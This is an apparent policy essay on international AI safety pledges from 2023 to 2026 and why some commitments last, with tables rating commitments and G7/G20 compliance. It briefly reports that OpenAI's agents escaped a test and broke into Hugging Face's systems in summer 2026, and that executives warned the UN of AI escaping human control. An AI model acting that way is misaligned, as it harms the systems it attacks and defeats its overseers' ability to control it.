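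Some companies have since loosened their pledges. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards were not ready. Its leaders argued that if one careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk instead.

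Both companies published their changes and the reasons for them, as the Seoul text allows. But the same text commits them to hold a model back if they can't keep its risks below the threshold, with no exception for what competitors do. The argument about competitors is serious, and it is also why governments wanted shared thresholds.

Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google in August 2025 of breaking its Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published safety information only weeks later. Google said it was honouring them. The Seoul text requires public reporting but sets no deadline, so nobody could settle the dispute.

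### From safety to investment and adoption

The summits' names show their focus moving away from safety. Britain held the AI Safety Summit, France the AI Action Summit, and India the AI Impact Summit. The shift had already begun in Seoul, where the South Korean science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, described the goals as safety, innovation and inclusion.

The French organisers wanted to cover topics they thought the earlier summits had neglected, such as AI's energy use, its effect on workers and how few countries have a say in governing it. In the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada, participants said they had launched actions to serve the public interest and narrow digital divides. In a short paragraph on trust and safety, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. Like its predecessors,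 the statement covered only civil uses of AI, according to Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

The concrete announcements in Paris were about subjects other than safety. The International Energy Agency set 10 April as the launch date for an observatory on AI's electricity use, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations*. President Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity because it had not addressed the speed of AI progress or the resulting risks.

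The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's statement, as ThePrint reported. They gave very different public reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security well enough.

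India's government moved further in the same direction. Earlier summits had emphasised frontier risks and voluntary commitments, but India gave more prominence to development, growth and inclusion, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The declaration's text, available from the Embassy of India in Belgrade as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), contains the word "voluntary" ten times but never "safety". Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" supports "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks that anyone can adapt. The signatories only "take note" of most of the other initiatives.

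This made the declaration easy to sign. The embassy's list has 89 endorsers, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. Either figure is about three times the number that signed at Bletchley. The large sums at the summit were for investment. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) put them at $200 billion. According to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, claimed more than $250 billion for infrastructure alone.

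India's reasons deserve more sympathy than the declaration's wording does. Bengio and colleagues estimate that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than a tenth does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A government in the second group may reasonably care more about access to the technology than about restricting models that its companies will never build. In his foreword to the same report, Vaishnaw wrote that safety in the Global South is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness. He also called the world's risk management frameworks "still immature" and praised thresholds for dangerous capabilities as a practical approach, but his government left them out of the declaration at the summit it hosted that month.

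### After the incidents of summer 2026

Control returned to the agenda after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. More than 1,200 experts signed a petition for a way to manage the pace of AI development (*More than 1200 AI experts call for framework*). Twenty American organisations wrote to the Senate on 16 September that companies' promises of transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The organisations, including ARI (2026), which published the letter, asked for binding standards and compulsory independent audits.

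Five days later, a group of governments, with the leaders of Norway and Finland listed first, made similar demands in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They said companies should accept mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators. They also wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

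The published list has leaders or ministers from 20 countries, along with Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing. The signatories therefore included few governments with a leading developer to regulate. The call contains hardly any commitments in the strict sense, because almost everything in it is a request to others and no signatory promised to make testing compulsory at home.

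On 23 September, executives from three leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that AI systems might soon improve themselves and escape human control, as Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported. The British government backed global standards at the meeting, but the American government opposed new international structures, according to Pandey's *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (2026).

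The American government preferred to deal directly with China. After a summit in Washington that week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The channel could matter a great deal if one country's agents attacked the other's systems and each government had to work out whether the attack was deliberate. Wu found that China's one-page statement gave little detail. The White House also announced that the two leaders preferred the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

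In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agreement is the first of these pledges to cover military uses, which the four summits had left out, but outsiders have no way to check whether the two sides keep it.

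### The Paris Call

President Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, most of them by video. The result was the Paris Call, the only pledge since the summer incidents that governments and companies in several countries have signed together. The text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) goes further than Seoul's in some respects:

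- Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down a model, including during training and when they use it only internally.
- All signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.
- Governments commit to secure channels for whistleblowers who report systemic risks.

The shutdown promise would cover a test like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from in July. An outsider can also check in a year or two whether the repository exists.

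Other passages of the Paris text are more cautious. The September call had asked for mandatory testing, but in the Paris text, which companies also signed, developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", consistent with existing arrangements. Signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents. The text sets no deadlines. It cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork but omits the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

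*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration was too weak. The signatories agreed no shared limits on risk. Macron argued that risks to collective security were already real and that governments and companies had to act on them together. A softer text can bring companies in, and this one brought in OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta, both of which had signed at Seoul and had joined the White House accord in September. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but neither the United States nor China signed.

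The Paris Call's list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer includes the company Sakana AI. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification", but none of the versions creates a body to carry it out.

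A week later, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology, according to Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. The United States signed this one, along with the United Kingdom, India, Japan and the Emirates. Keeping a powerful model away from criminals can prevent harm, but the agreement would do nothing about a model that behaves dangerously under its owner's control.

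China has promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Governments signed the agreement on it in July, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). Britain wants to take international standards to the G20 in 2027, when it holds the presidency, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover most frontier developers, but it would need the consent of the American government, which opposed new structures in September.

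## Why some commitments lasted, and what that implies for the pledges

Most pledges made since 2023 have no deadline and nobody to check whether they are kept. Many early national commitments had the same gaps, but some lasted anyway. A named owner is the feature most often associated with a commitment's survival. Deadlines mostly make failure easier to see. Putting a commitment in statute helps it outlive the government that made it, but does not get the work done on time.

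### Twelve commitments compared

Each rating below reflects the wording at the time of the promise, not what officials added later.

| Commitment | Named owner | Deadline | Precise product | Legal basis | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US plan for AI standards (2019) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Executive order | Delivered; its purpose now rests on an act of Congress |
| US regulators' AI plans (2019) | No | Yes | Yes | Executive order | Five of 41 agencies had published one by late 2022 |
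| US inventories of AI uses (2020) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Executive order | Lasting, now under an act of Congress |
| China's capability to assess and control AI (2017) | No | Yes | No | Cabinet notice | Met for content, not for behaviour |
| Canada's AI & Society programme (2017) | Yes | No | Partly | None | Lasting |
| Japan's human-centric principles (2019) | Yes | No | No | None | Lasting, as voluntary guidelines |
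| India's ethics councils (2018) | No | No | Partly | None | Unverifiable |
| British Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2018) | Yes | Yes | Partly | None | Broken up in 2025 |
| EU ethics guidelines (2018) | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Published a month late; much of the content is now law |
| International Panel on AI (2018) | Partly | No | No | None | Replaced |
| Shared risk thresholds, Seoul (2024) | No | Yes | No | None | Dropped |
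| Companies' safety frameworks, Seoul (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Mostly published; some since loosened |

Of the six commitments with a clear owner, only the British Centre has not lasted. None of the four without a clear owner is known to have been fully kept. But a clear owner may partly be a sign that a willing body already existed, since that is when a government can most easily name one. NIST, for example, existed long before the 2019 order.

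The effect of dedicated money is harder to test, because only the Canadian programme and the British Centre had identifiable funds of their own, and only one of them lasted. Stanford HAI judged that American agencies wrote their 2024 compliance plans without much new money.

None of the twelve had an outside auditor from the start. The American commitments got one later in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence: Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) made 35 recommendations on AI to 19 agencies. The GAO could interview officials and ask them for documents, and it found that the White House science office had never told agencies which of them had to write a plan for regulating AI. The Stanford researchers had received no answer on this point. The GAO recommended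 that the office tell the agencies, but the office disagreed and had sent the GAO no update by July 2024.

The GAO had closed only three of its first 22 recommendations by that summer, one of them because a new executive order happened to satisfy it. An auditor with access can find out who is responsible for a failure, but the GAO can't make an agency fix it.

### What deadlines and statutes do

The Stanford audit allows a closer test of deadlines, because Lawrence and colleagues recorded whether each of the 45 duties had one. They report that dated deliverables did better in the executive orders. Their results add up as follows:

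| Duties | Number | Met | Unclear | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated, in the two executive orders | 22 | 7 | 12 | 3 |
| Undated, in the two executive orders | 17 | 4 | 13 | 0 |
| Dated, in the AI in Government Act | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Undated, in the AI in Government Act | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the orders, agencies met 32 percent of the dated duties and 24 percent of the undated ones. If they had met two more of the undated duties, the gap would have reversed. With the act included, the gap almost disappears, at 27 percent against 26 percent.

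The larger difference between dated and undated duties is how often outsiders can tell what happened. The researchers could tell for 14 of the 26 dated duties but only 5 of the 19 undated ones, and all seven confirmed failures had a date. This is partly because of their method, which could count a missing record as a failure once a deadline had passed but usually left an undated duty unclear. Any other outsider would have the same problem judging undated duties.

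President Biden's October 2023 order fits the theory that commitments get carried out when they have an owner, a deadline and a specific product. In *Artificial Intelligence: Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024), the GAO examined 13 of the order's requirements, all due by the end of March 2024. Each had a responsible office. For example, the Office of Management and Budget had to convene a council of chief AI officers, and the personnel office had to issue guidance on pay. By June, agencies had fully carried out all 13, though two only required officials to consider something. The GAO had chosen requirements with clear deliverables, so its result can't show how vaguer ones fared.

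Agencies met none of the AI in Government Act's four deadlines, even though the duties had owners, definite products and a statute behind them. By May 2024 the personnel office had estimated the number of AI posts in government, but it still hadn't set up the job category due in July 2022. A likely reason is that the work was harder than convening a council, which an official can do with a single invitation. A new job category affects how agencies across the government hire.

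But President Trump revoked the successful order seven months after the GAO's count. The act was still in force, and in September 2025 the GAO named it among the laws guiding agencies' use of AI. The American cases suggest that a clear task and pressure from the top helped get commitments carried out, and that putting a commitment into law helped it last.

### Rival explanations

A change of government explains the revocation well, but it explains less elsewhere. The same British party promised to put the Centre on a statutory footing and then dropped the plan, and the British and American testing institutes have both survived a change of governing party. Some failures under Trump's two orders could have occurred because agencies doubted whether a policy would outlast the president, but a president alone cannot cancel an act of Congress.

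Obsolescence is a poor explanation for the failure of either the British Centre or the American job category. Faster progress in AI should have made the Centre's work on algorithms in public services more useful and the job category more urgent. Advances in AI can still make early wording obsolete, as when ChatGPT exposed a gap in the European Commission's 2021 proposal.

Public events such as the attack on Hugging Face are better at explaining why governments make commitments than why those commitments last. The Seoul ministers made their promise on thresholds when interest in frontier AI was high, then let it lapse within nine months. A pledge written after an incident needs someone whose job is to continue the work once attention fades.

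Some commitments may have failed because nobody meant them to bind. This is plainly true of the American research plans. But the non-binding form of an international pledge is weak evidence of what a government intends. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (*The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, 2023) analysed more than 3,000 non-binding agreements made by American officials over three decades. They obtained some through freedom-of-information requests to more than twenty agencies and interviewed officials about why they chose this form.

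Non-binding agreements are attractive mainly because they are convenient. A US president can make one on almost any subject without Congress's approval, and until September 2023 the administration had no general duty to report or publish it. John Kerry, then secretary of state, told Congress in 2015 that the nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty because "you can't pass a treaty anymore". A government can therefore intend to comply with an agreement but make it non-binding because its legislature is deadlocked.

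Non-binding texts can be precise, and some lead to law. Declarations on the Baltic Sea in 1988 and 1992 prepared the way for a binding convention in 1992. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, distinguishes an agreement's legal form from how much it demands and whether anyone reviews compliance. The companies' commitments at Seoul were demanding but not binding. Their greater weakness was the lack of review, since companies reported on themselves.

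### What G7 and G20 promises show

No central record of American non-binding agreements existed, so it is hard to calculate how often governments keep them. Promises by G7 and G20 leaders are much better documented. Each year, research groups at the University of Toronto, working with a Russian university on the G20, select some of the leaders' commitments and look for public evidence of what each member did. They give +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial and −1 for none, and convert the average to a percentage.

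The compliance scores are high. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives an average score of 80 percent for 20 commitments. *AI for Global Governance* (Rapson and Kirton, 2024) uses a stricter measure that counts only promises fully met, and puts the historical rate at 62 percent for the G7 and 54 percent for the G20.

Rapson and Kirton also modelled which features went with compliance, using 5,994 assessments of G7 members and 7,940 of G20 members. They describe the effects as changes in probability, but one of them is a rise of 110 percent, which would take a probability of 54 percent past certainty. The figures must therefore be changes in odds. Applied to a G20 commitment with an average chance of being fully met, they work out as follows:

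| Feature of the G20 commitment | Change in odds | Chance of full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Average commitment | None | 54% |
| Mentions money | −55% | About 35% |
| Mentions a date | −40% | About 41% |
| Uses more binding language | +37% | About 62% |
| Follows a ministerial meeting held before the summit | +55% | About 65% |

G7 members also complied with a commitment more often when they had set up a body of officials to work on the same subject, which supports the case for a named owner.

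Leaders may attach dates and sums to harder tasks, and a specific promise is easier to fail, so lower compliance with such promises does not show that negotiators should leave these details out. All eight G7 members got full marks on the Kananaskis promise of "taking actions that support biological diversity and restore nature", which almost any environmental programme would satisfy. The lowest score, 31 percent, was for a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, and no member got full marks on it.

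AI promises have the same problem. In 2023, G20 leaders promised to promote cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI". The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2024) gave them 95 percent for compliance, with only Argentina and Mexico falling short of full marks. A government could earn that score without making any AI system safer.

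Other studies disagree about which wording improves compliance. Kulik, in *G7 France*, a volume on the 2026 Évian summit, reports that compliance with G7 promises on gender averaged 76 percent when they included text on how to carry them out and 73 percent when they did not. Promises that mentioned a dollar amount had some of the highest compliance, the opposite of the G20 result. Larionova, Rakhmangulov and Shelepov (2018), in *Explaining G20 and BRICS Compliance*, found an average compliance score of +0.64 for G20 promises with their own accountability mechanism and +0.37 for those with a timeline. This favours building in a review, but the first average is based on only four promises.

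Rapson and Kirton think ministerial meetings and binding language are the most plausible causes of better compliance. So if Britain takes AI standards to the G20 in 2027, a meeting of AI ministers beforehand may help more than another paragraph in the leaders' declaration.

### How far the evidence goes

A dozen cases are too few to support a forecast. Six features, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations have no example. Even with thousands of assessments, Rapson and Kirton could explain only 7 to 8 percent of the variation in compliance. Their G7 model also links British hosts with higher compliance and French and Canadian hosts with lower compliance. This fits what happened to the French-Canadian panel on AI, but the match may be a coincidence.

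Surviving bodies are also easier to find because they have websites, while an office that closed quietly in 2020 may have left nothing in English. Starting from the promises in the strategies reduces this problem, but researchers have translated and studied some governments' texts far more than others'.

Summit research has a similar bias. Larionova and colleagues count 1,656 G20 commitments from 2008 to 2015, of which researchers monitored 127. Scott, in *G7 France*, reports that leaders at the 2025 G7 summit made 70 commitments on AI, quantum and other digital technology. The compliance report scored six commitments on the digital economy. Researchers choose the promises most central to each summit, which governments probably try hardest to keep, so compliance across all commitments is likely to be lower than the reported rates.

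A dropped promise may still have trained people, such as the British Centre's specialists, or set terms that others used. One way to test this is to check whether the later body names the earlier work in its own documents, as Japan did in its 2024 guidelines for business. This test misses officials who learned the subject in one office and applied it in another, so it probably underestimates what dropped promises achieved.

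### One clause, rated and rewritten

In the Paris Call of November 2026, governments and companies promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their AI evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This is one of the more definite promises in the text, but it has few of the six features:

| Feature | In the clause | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | No; all signatories share the task | Each can wait for another to begin |
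| Deadline | No | Nobody can call the repository late |
| Dedicated money | No | It depends on a willing host |
| Legal basis | No | A signatory can stop without penalty |
| Outside auditor | No; the text mentions verification but creates no body for it | Missing results may go unnoticed |
| Precise product | Partly; a repository is easy to recognise, but "non-sensitive" is open to interpretation | Outsiders can see that it exists, but not whether it is complete |

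The two Seoul promises of 2024 are the closest precedents for the repository. Most companies published a safety framework because each had to produce its own document by a fixed date. The governments shared the vaguer task of setting thresholds and never finished it. The repository is better defined than those thresholds were, but it is just as unclear who is responsible for it. If one government takes it on, a website will probably appear within a year or two, with results mostly from developers that already publish them. If no government does, the repository may never open.

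A version that a third party could check might read:

> The French government will open a public repository of AI safety evaluations by 30 September 2027 and fund it until the end of 2032. From the opening date, each signatory company will deposit a report there within 30 days of releasing a model. The report will list every safety evaluation of the model, who carried it out, and either the result or the reason for withholding it. By 30 June 2027 the signatory governments will appoint and fund an evaluator independent of the companies. The companies will give the evaluator access to their test records. Each January the evaluator will name the models released in the previous year whose reports are missing or incomplete.

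Access to test records is the most important addition, because without it a company could leave out a bad result and nobody would know. It is also the addition companies are most likely to refuse. Some companies that signed the Paris Call might not sign a stricter text. Those that did might also score lower on compliance than under the original wording, simply because an evaluator would report every missing document.

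The rewritten clause still has no legal basis. President Macron's term ends in May 2027, four months before the repository would open, so it would be up to his successor to keep the promise. The French parliament could pass a law protecting the host and its funding. The companies' reports would remain voluntary unless the EU, or another market too large for them to leave, made reporting a condition of selling models there.
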